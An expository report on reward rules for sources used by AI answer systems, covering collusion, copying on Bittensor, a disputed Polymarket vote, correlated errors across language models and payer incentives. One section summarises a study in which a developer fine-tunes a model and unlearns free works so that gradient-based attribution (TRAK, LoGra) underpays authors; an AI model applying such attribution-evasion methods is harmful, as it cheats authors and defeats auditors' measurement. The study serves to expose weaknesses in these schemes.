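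Kong's determinant-based rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, but only for a producer acting alone. In Case A, two producers who share a coin-toss list earn about 3.5 times as much under that rule as two honest callers. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) notes that honesty can't be a dominant strategy if everyone may collude. If only a fraction may collude and the rest are honest, a designer can look for payments that make honesty the colluders' best choice.

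Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate exactly how large a group has to be to gain under Miller and colleagues' rule, which scores the forecast that each report implies. They assume that members agree on a strategy before getting their signals and can't share those signals afterwards. In their example with 100 people and the quadratic rule, no group of 27 or fewer can gain. A more cautious group, whose members deviate only if they would gain whichever signal they get, needs about 45 members.

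For the bridge, their formula gives 49 in Case A, so 50 producers out of 100 could gain by always writing "open". Three are enough in Case B, where checks are so unreliable that an honest report earns barely more than an unchecked one, so a small amount of guaranteed agreement makes up the difference.

These thresholds are numbers of sites, and one person can be behind many sites. At 2 cents a page, one producer could supply all 50 for a dollar. Checking who owns each site would restore some of the protection. Random audits would also help against a coin-toss list, because it is wrong about half the time. They would help much less against a shared call, since it is as accurate as an honest one.

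### Mistakes that nobody arranged

Sources can also make the same mistake without colluding. Fifty newspapers may print one news agency's story, and several travel sites may draw on one database of road closures. Many sites may also use the same language model to write their pages.

Suppose ten pages report that the bridge is closed, and all of them reprint an agency reporter who made one call. In Case A, the chance that the bridge is closed is 79 percent, so about one time in five it is open and all ten pages are wrong. A system that treated the pages as ten independent calls would be almost certain that the bridge was closed. The many-claim rule would also pay these pages 0.45, instead of the 0.27 it would pay separate callers, because the pages always match. The widely repeated facts in Mobius and colleagues' news index are uncertain in the same way, because nobody knows how many of their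 publishers had checked them.

Language models add a newer kind of shared origin, since different models often choose the same wrong answer, as they did in the test on Colombian law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the overlap is larger for models that share a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was no lower after the researchers removed questions whose answers may have been in the training data. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

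A formula that Bara derives turns such figures into a number of independent sources. If m reports are equally reliable and every pair has errors with correlation ρ, they contain as much information as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters and a hundred are worth 1.3. Even at 0.2, within the human range, a hundred forecasters are worth fewer than five. The formula is exact only for normally distributed errors, and forecasters' errors are partly similar because the same events surprise everyone. The three models are also old. But the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

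Peer prediction and Truthful Text Summarization both assume that one source's errors don't make another's more likely. Writing many pages with the same few models undermines that assumption. Such pages may agree almost perfectly and still provide little more evidence than one source.

Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, show that using a variety of models helps when manipulation affects their readings differently. A landowner who earns credits for carbon stored in soil can dry the site before the measurement, which makes most of the models that estimate carbon read too high. If every model's reading rises by the same amount, no rule based on the readings alone can distinguish this from a real increase in carbon. If the readings change by different amounts, the pattern reveals the drying. In tests on 37,280 European soil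 samples, methods that ignored the problem credited up to 57 percent too much carbon, while the paper's approach stayed close to the truth but had a larger error when nobody cheated. The tests simulated the drying instead of measuring the same soil wet and dry.

In the bridge example, a forged closure notice is the equivalent of drying the soil. Ten sites that rely on the notice will all repeat it, but a traffic camera's footage, a bus company's schedule and a driver's photograph would not all change in the same way.

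### A disputed vote at Polymarket

Some systems already use a group's agreement to settle what is true, and people have attacked them for money. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, settles disputed outcomes by a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. In March 2025, bets worth about $7 million depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. No deal had been signed, but the market settled as "yes". *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reported that one voter with about 1.3 million tokens, among the five largest stakes, had voted for that outcome. UMA's supporters argued that the system worked as intended. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reported that Polymarket acknowledged the result went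 against users' expectations but left it in place and refused refunds.

The vote resembles the ferry company's situation, because people who report on an event may gain from a false report about it. An answer system has no tokens, but a producer with many pages has a similar advantage over producers with one, and pages cost much less than 1.3 million tokens. The web is safer in other ways, because a language model that reads the sources can weigh a government's statement more heavily than a blog's, and an auditor could have checked whether Ukraine had signed anything. It isn't clear that the false result made anyone much money.

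### Copied scores on Bittensor

The closest parallel to paying publishers for agreement is Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own digital currency. It consists of many separate markets, called subnets, in which "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the median, which is weighted by how much currency each validator has at stake.

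Scoring miners takes effort, and scores used to be published immediately, so many validators copied them. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that the best copiers earned more than any honest validator. These copiers calculated the median of everyone's published scores, which predicted the consensus better than one validator's own evaluation.

The same would happen with the bridge. In Case A, a producer who copies the majority answer from many honest pages is almost always right. Under the many-claim rule, that producer earns 0.34 per bridge without paying for any calls, compared with 0.27 for an honest caller.

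Bittensor defends against copying by keeping scores encrypted for a while, so that copiers can see only old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) simulated this defence using historical data from 30 subnets and a copier who held 5 percent of the stake. With delays of up to about 23 hours, the copier's return fell below the median validator's in 20 of the 30 subnets. In all 30, however, copying still earned more than delegating the stake to an honest validator, who keeps 18 percent of the return by default.

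An updated version, Commit Reveal 3.0, launched in December 2024, according to Taostats. Bittensor now describes the feature as a solution to copying but adds that it works only if the miners' performance changes during the delay. If the rankings stay the same, old scores are good enough to copy.

A payer could use the same defence for sources by collecting sealed reports before anyone publishes. This would work well for a bridge that may or may not close each Saturday, because last week's report is little help in predicting this week's closure. It would fail for a bridge that closes for the whole summer, because a source could copy an earlier week's report. Sealing would also keep news from drivers until the deadline, and it can't protect rules that rely on public pages, such as Truthful Text Summarization.

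Influence in Bittensor depends on wealth. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 64 subnets up to February 2025. In more than half of them, fewer than 1 percent of the accounts held a majority of the stake, and one person can have several accounts. Validators' earnings depended much more on their stake than on how well their scores matched the consensus. The paper found that capping each account's stake would make a takeover harder, but people could evade the cap by splitting their stake across accounts unless the network can check that different accounts belong to different people. The network changed its rules in February 2025, so the concentration of stake may be different today.

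The web is harder to protect than a network of validators because anyone can create a website without a deposit, and sites don't all answer the same questions. But an answer system can check some claims against the highways office's log, while many of Bittensor's tasks, such as writing a summary, have no correct answer.

### Which rules withstand which attacks

A record does not stop every attack. A producer who copies an accurate published forecast earns the same score as its author, and a producer who makes one call can earn ten scores by reporting it on ten sites. Producers can also raise their scores by colluding. If one producer in Case A believes closure is 79 percent likely and another believes 4.5 percent, both can report 42 percent, which raises their combined quadratic score by 0.28 whether or not the bridge closes.

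Hanson's rule works better because it pays only for improvement on the previous forecast. A repeated forecast earns nothing, and a producer who moves the forecast in two steps from two sites earns the same as if they had moved it in one step. A producer with two sites could still mislead others with one and correct the forecast with the other, but has no reason to if the producers' pieces of information are substitutes.

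In the table, "resistant" means the attack earns no more than honest work, and "open" means no condition on the rule itself would prevent the attack.

| Reward rule | Copying | Collusion | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per appearance or citation | Open | Open | Open |
| Scoring against a record | Resistant if reports are sealed | Resistant to agreed false reports, open to averaging | Resistant if the payer verifies owners |
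| Paying for improvement on the last forecast, with a record | Resistant if the original reaches the payer first | Resistant if information consists of substitutes | Resistant if information consists of substitutes |
| Many-claim and determinant-based rules | Resistant if reports are sealed | Resistant to false lists if groups are small, open to shared calls | Resistant if the payer verifies owners |
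| Bayesian truth serum | Resistant if reports are sealed | Open | Resistant if the payer verifies owners |
| Truthful Text Summarization | Open | Resistant if the other pages are reliable on average and the group's answers carry no information | Resistant under the same conditions |
| Verifiable-content rewards | Open | Resistant to pages that vouch for each other | Open |
| Shapley division, including MaxShapley | Open | Open | Open |
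| Shapley division with a similarity discount | Open | Open | Resistant if the software recognises the copies |
| Shapley division by cluster | Open | Open | Resistant if the software recognises the copies and the split within clusters ignores false names |
| Full credit to the first reporter | Resistant if publication times are reliable | Open | Resistant if the software recognises the copies |

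## Whether the payer has reason to measure honestly and pay enough

The company that runs the answer system can gain by gaming a reward rule, just as producers can, because it both measures what each source contributed and pays for it. Suppose it has promised 10 cents for the part of an answer that reports the bridge closure, divided equally among the pages that support it. The newspaper and the highways office both report the closure, and the highways office charges nothing, so the company owes the newspaper 5 cents. If its software retrieves four more free pages with the same news, the newspaper's share falls to 1.7 cents. The reader gets the same answer, and the company saves 3.3 cents by adding duplicates, a trick that producers also use.

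### What the payer controls

Retrieval is the easiest place for the payer to save money. The software can favor free pages, or pages under a flat licence, over pages that charge for each use. Nobody could prove this from a single answer, because the free pages may match the question better.

The company also chooses how to measure contribution. Suppose 20 publishers reported the closure, but only five have signed up for payment. If all 20 are credited equally, the company pays out a quarter of the 10 cents and keeps the rest, unless it has promised to distribute the whole amount. A global index like the one Mobius and colleagues built would show how many publishers reported a fact, but the company would own the index, and a publisher couldn't check how many others were listed.

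Finally, the company decides what to disclose. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analysed about 14,000 real interactions with AI search products. Gemini gave no citations in 92 percent of its responses, and Perplexity visited about a dozen relevant websites per question but credited only a few. GPT-4o was hard to audit because its search logs seemed to leave out more of what it had found. A page the software visited may not have influenced the answer, so missing citations don't measure unpaid use. Without the logs, publishers can't tell whether an uncited page was used.

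### Learning more from authors and paying them less

An obvious remedy is to have a neutral outsider do the measuring. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Dartmouth College, tested whether that is enough. It studied schemes that pay authors for training data according to how strongly their writing influenced the text a model generates. Researchers, attribution companies and music collecting societies have all proposed such schemes.

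The paper's threat model has four parties. An author owns a work in the training data, a developer trains and runs the model, a user receives the output, and a third-party attributor measures influence. Some training data, such as out-of-copyright books, is free to the developer. For each sampled point in the output, the attributor ranks all the training examples by influence and pays equally for the top 1,000. Each free example in the top 1,000 saves the developer money.

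The conditions favor the attributor, who receives authentic copies of the works and the actual model that wrote the output. The developer can only train the model further before releasing it. It can't edit the works, submit a decoy model, or learn which measurement method the attributor uses. It also can't stop using the authors' works, because an attack counts only if the model keeps the value it got from them.

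That can be enough because the two methods in the test, TRAK and LoGra, compare gradients, and texts with large gradients can dominate the scores. A text's gradient shows how the model's internal numbers would have to change to predict that text better, so the better the model has learned a text, the smaller its gradient. In the fine-tuning attack, the developer trains the model further on the authors' works, which shrinks their gradients. In the combined attack, the developer also uses unlearning, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the free works and so enlarges their gradients. Both attacks shift the scores toward the free works.

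Keating and colleagues ran the attacks on NanoGPT, a tiny language model with about 11 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on the 20 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, treating five as free and 15 as belonging to authors, and repeated the experiment with five different splits of the books. The model continued 200 excerpts, 10 from each book, and the attributor examined five points in each continuation. GPT-4o then named the book that each continuation most resembled.

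| | Next-character accuracy on the authors' works | GPT-4o names the right book | Authors' pay under TRAK | Authors' pay under LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.1% | 67.4% | | |
| Fine-tuning | 60.5% | 82.4% | −9.1% | −6.9% |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 58.0% | 79.2% | −35.8% | −15.3% |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | −62.5% | −16.7% |

Before the attacks, the authors received 72 cents of every dollar, close to their 75 percent share of the books. Under the strongest attack, the worst-hit author lost 88.6 percent with TRAK and 43.4 percent with LoGra. The researchers also trained a model on only the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. The attack cut George Lucas's share from 45 to 10 cents, although the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star.

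Pay fell while the text came to sound more like the authors, the reverse of what the scheme intends. But the experiment doesn't show that the strongest attack would be worth making. It lowered accuracy from 68.1 to 48.4 percent, which is a heavy loss for a company that sells a model and is hard to reconcile with the paper's own condition that an attack preserve the model's usefulness. GPT-4o's test measures whether a text sounds like *Moby-Dick*, not whether it is good. Even fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 7.6 points to save 9.1 percent under TRAK. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model memorises its training passages instead of learning general patterns, and they are extending the work to models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They also stress that their argument doesn't cover every attribution-based scheme.

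### From training data to retrieved pages

The gradient trick itself doesn't apply to answer systems, which pay for pages their software has just retrieved. A method such as MaxShapley, which Patel and colleagues run alongside the search model, scores only the text of the pages and the answer.

The broader argument does carry over. The company gains from a source, pays according to a score, and makes ordinary design choices that can lower the score more than they lower the gain. For example, if a company trains its model on a newspaper's archive, the model can draft an answer about the bridge's weight limit from memory and consult the newspaper's page only to confirm it. The newspaper would then earn nothing under Google's rule, which excludes pages that merely confirm facts. As in the Dartmouth experiment, the newspaper earns less because the model has learned more from it. This can't happen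 with an unexpected closure on Saturday, which no model could have learned about in advance.

Replacing a paid page with a free one has a similar limit. It costs the company nothing when many pages report the same fact, but it doesn't work when only one site has the ferry timetable, at least until another site republishes it for free.

Retrieval payments are also easier to check than training payments. Anyone who has the question, the retrieved pages and the answer can recompute a contribution score, whereas recomputing TRAK requires the model and the whole training corpus. But recomputing the score doesn't reveal which paid pages the software skipped.

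### Four remedies

Third-party measurement helps only if the measurer can also see the choices made before the measurement. For an answer system, the measurer would need a complete log of searches and an independent index to compare it with. The Internet Licensing Collective stands between publishers and Yahoo, but its split, as quoted by Deck, counts uses that include retrieval and grounding. Both happen inside Yahoo's software, so the collective would need Yahoo's records to measure them.

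Letting publishers do the measuring would be no better. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, studied payment for musicians whose recordings train AI models. They prove that creators who can edit their own contribution scores gain by smoothing them, even if the average stays the same, because people who dislike risk prefer a steady income. No contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty can prevent this. They conclude that someone other than the creator, such as an auditor or a collecting society, has to oversee the measurement.

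**A fixed payment pool** gives the payer less reason to score publishers too low. If the company must pay out half its revenue whatever the scores are, a lower score for one publisher only moves money to another. But Keating and colleagues' attack still works if free works can claim a share of the pool. If the company has a $300 fund and counts free pages as half of the contributions, the reporter whose article supplied the other half gets $150 and the company keeps the rest. Requiring the company to divide the fund only among paid publishers would remove this saving. The company would then have no reason to favor free pages in retrieval, since a paid page would cost nothing extra. It could still favor a publisher that threatened to sue, and it would still decide which revenue goes into the pool. Perplexity's promise of 80 percent, for example, covered a single $5 subscription plan.

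A published formula makes it harder for a company to change the payments unnoticed, but producers can adapt their pages to it, as they do in the VCR game in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026). Secrecy also has drawbacks in Zhang and colleagues' model. Creators who overestimate how well the platform measures their contribution work too hard, which benefits the platform, while those who underestimate it leave, and only disclosure corrects these beliefs. A company could publish the formula and keep secret only which claims it will audit, since random audits require unpredictable draws but not a secret rule.

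**Audits by publishers** need few answers, but these must be an independent random sample of the answers that used the publisher's pages. If the company's records omit 10 percent of the answers that used a newspaper's page, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of containing at least one omission. If the records omit only 1 percent, the newspaper needs about 300 answers for a similar chance. The sample is hard to get because the newspaper sees neither the readers' questions nor the pages the software retrieved. It can put questions to the software itself, but a new search often finds different pages.

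Publishers in Google's pilot have even less information. Rijo reports that their payments change from month to month without a stated reason, and that transfers may differ from estimated earnings because of taxes or local payment thresholds. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* argues that the tools for recording which pages a system used already exist, so disclosure is an engineering choice.

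### When the score is too noisy to pay on

Even an honest measurement can be too inaccurate to use. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a creator receives a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the platform attributes to their work. The accuracy of the measurement is its informativeness,

I = Cov(measured contribution, true contribution) / Var(measured contribution),

which normally runs from 0, when the score is pure noise, to 1, when it is a perfect guide. A platform that cares only about its own profit should pay no royalty at all, because it would have to compensate creators for the extra risk. If an auditor or regulator also wants payments to follow contributions, the best royalty rate is I/α, limited to between 0 and 100 percent, where α measures the creator's dislike of risk.

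To estimate I, they trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one artist each time. Two standard attribution methods were about equally good at ranking the artists, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, so the two methods would lead to very different payments. The typical signal was a twentieth as strong as the noise, which gives an I of about 0.05. With α = 2, the royalty rate would be about 2 percent, compared with 25 percent if the signal were as strong as the noise.

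Judging six web pages against one answer is an easier problem, so these numbers may not apply to retrieval. The conclusion about fixed fees is still relevant, because a flat licence also gives the payer no score to understate. But a fixed fee, like the newspaper's flat licence, doesn't reward effort, which the basic model leaves out.

Competition between payers may not improve measurement much. Zhang and colleagues find that when catalogues are licensed exclusively, a platform gains from measuring better only if it overtakes the most accurate platform, even though smaller improvements would benefit creators and platforms as a whole.

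### Consent costs less than reporting

A producer joins a payment scheme if doing so leaves it at least as well off as staying out. Staying out has become easier in Britain, where the competition authority has required Google to let publishers opt out of its generative search features without losing visibility in ordinary search, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

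Opting out doesn't bring back lost readers, though, if other pages report the same news. Suppose an article about the closure costs $300 and used to earn $300 from visitors. If AI Overviews cut its income by 38 percent, the fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured, it earns $186. The Overview can answer the driver's question from the other pages, so the newspaper earns $186 from visitors whether or not it joins. Any payment above zero then makes joining better than staying out, but the newspaper needs $114 to afford the next article. If no other page has the news, opting out would keep readers on the newspaper's site and earn the full $300, so the company would have to pay at least $114 to get its consent.

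A company can therefore buy consent from easily replaced sources for far less than it costs to keep them reporting.

### Creators who choose whether to share

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform where each creator chooses how much quality to produce, at a rising cost, and how much of it to share with the platform's AI. The AI's quality is α times the total quality that creators share. Visitors come for the human content, then divide their attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to creators, in proportion to the quality each shared.

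A creator with quality x does best to share everything if ρ is above

x / (x + R + αS),

and nothing if it is below, where R is the total quality of the other creators and S is the part of it that they share. Suppose there are 20 equal creators and α is 0.5. The threshold is 5 percent if nobody else shares, and 3.4 percent if everybody else does. For a creator who produces as much as all the others combined, the thresholds are 50 and 40 percent. Large producers lose more by strengthening a competitor, which fits The Information's report that several larger publishers have stayed out of Google's pilot, though they may simply be bargaining.

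Small producers can end up in something like a prisoner's dilemma. The rewards below assume the 20 equal creators, a ρ of 10 percent, and fixed quality and traffic.

| | Share of total visitor revenue for one creator |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 5.0% |
| Only this creator shares | 5.1% |
| Everybody shares | 3.5% |
| Everybody else shares | 3.4% |

Each creator gains by sharing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody shared. An extension of the model gives the AI data of its own from the start. If that data is worth as much as the 20 creators' work combined, the threshold falls from 5 to 2 percent, so a company that already has a large archive can pay less for consent.

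As the number of creators grows, the ρ needed to get everyone to share keeps falling, provided that their costs are broadly similar. But among equal creators, total quality always rises with ρ, so a platform that pays the minimum gets lower total quality than one that pays more. In the simulations, a more powerful AI lowered the payment needed for consent but raised the platform's most profitable payment, because creators competing with a strong AI produce less unless they receive part of its revenue.

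The model assumes that the platform paying creators is honest, commits to ρ in advance, and measures each creator's contribution exactly. The model also assumes that creators can keep content from the AI by withholding it, but on the web a copier can restate it. Pachal reports that data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content, and that very little of the money reaches newsrooms.

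### When nobody can tell who made the content

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* assumes that the platform can't distinguish human work from AI output. Each creator either makes an item by hand for the niche they know, at a cost, or has an AI model generate one for free in a random niche. Items earn more where demand is high relative to supply. Because the AI model is imperfect, it makes too many items for some niches and too few for others.

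The platform pays a fixed bonus for each item that reaches a revenue threshold. It doesn't need an AI detector, because items in neglected niches earn the most and AI rarely produces them. The bonus moves supply closer to demand and raises the platform's revenue, but past some point further bonuses cost more than they bring in. AI content never disappears, because creators switch to handwork only until it pays the same as using AI. A bonus that is too large can leave the market without any equilibrium. The paper concludes that threshold schemes are among the most profitable for the platform under some conditions, including a fairly low commission.

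If the AI covers the niches well enough, every creator uses it unless the platform sets a threshold that handmade items can reach. In the paper's simplest example, half of the demand is for items the AI seldom makes, and a handmade item costs what it would earn if supply matched demand. Without a bonus, some creators keep working by hand only if less than about 14 percent of the AI's output goes to that half.

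In the model, the platform has a reason to pay enough because it loses engagement when niches go unserved. It has a reason to measure honestly because each item's revenue is public, so creators can see whether they have earned the bonus. Both reasons are weaker for an answer system. Nobody outside the company sees how much revenue a source brought in, and a driver who never hears about a cracked pier won't complain that the answer left it out.

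### Sums too small to change anything

Many publishers doubt that these formulas matter to them. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, argues that the big licensing deals are outliers and that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

The payment data mostly support him. Rijo puts the largest direct deals at up to $50 million a year. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion fetches to earn as much. Several small and midsize sites get payments from Google's pilot equal to less than 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue, which is under $200 a year for a site that earns $200,000 from advertising. Rijo points out that this isn't an average for all participants.

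Whether $200 can change behaviour depends on what it must cover. At 2 cents a call, it would cover 10,000 calls to the highways office. If each call takes five minutes of a $30-an-hour worker's time, it costs $2.50, and $200 covers 80 calls. It doesn't cover one $300 article. So the objection is strong for original reporting and weaker for routine checks, provided that the payment is tied to the checks and doesn't arrive as an unexplained monthly total.

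Low payments don't prove that the sources are worth little, because a company that can replace a page with another one can offer almost nothing for it. A larger payment pool would help the sources whose costs it covers, but scoring them also costs money. Truthful Text Summarization costs about 7 cents per question, so a company that paid its sources 1 cent per answer would spend about seven times as much on scoring them unless it scored only a sample of answers.
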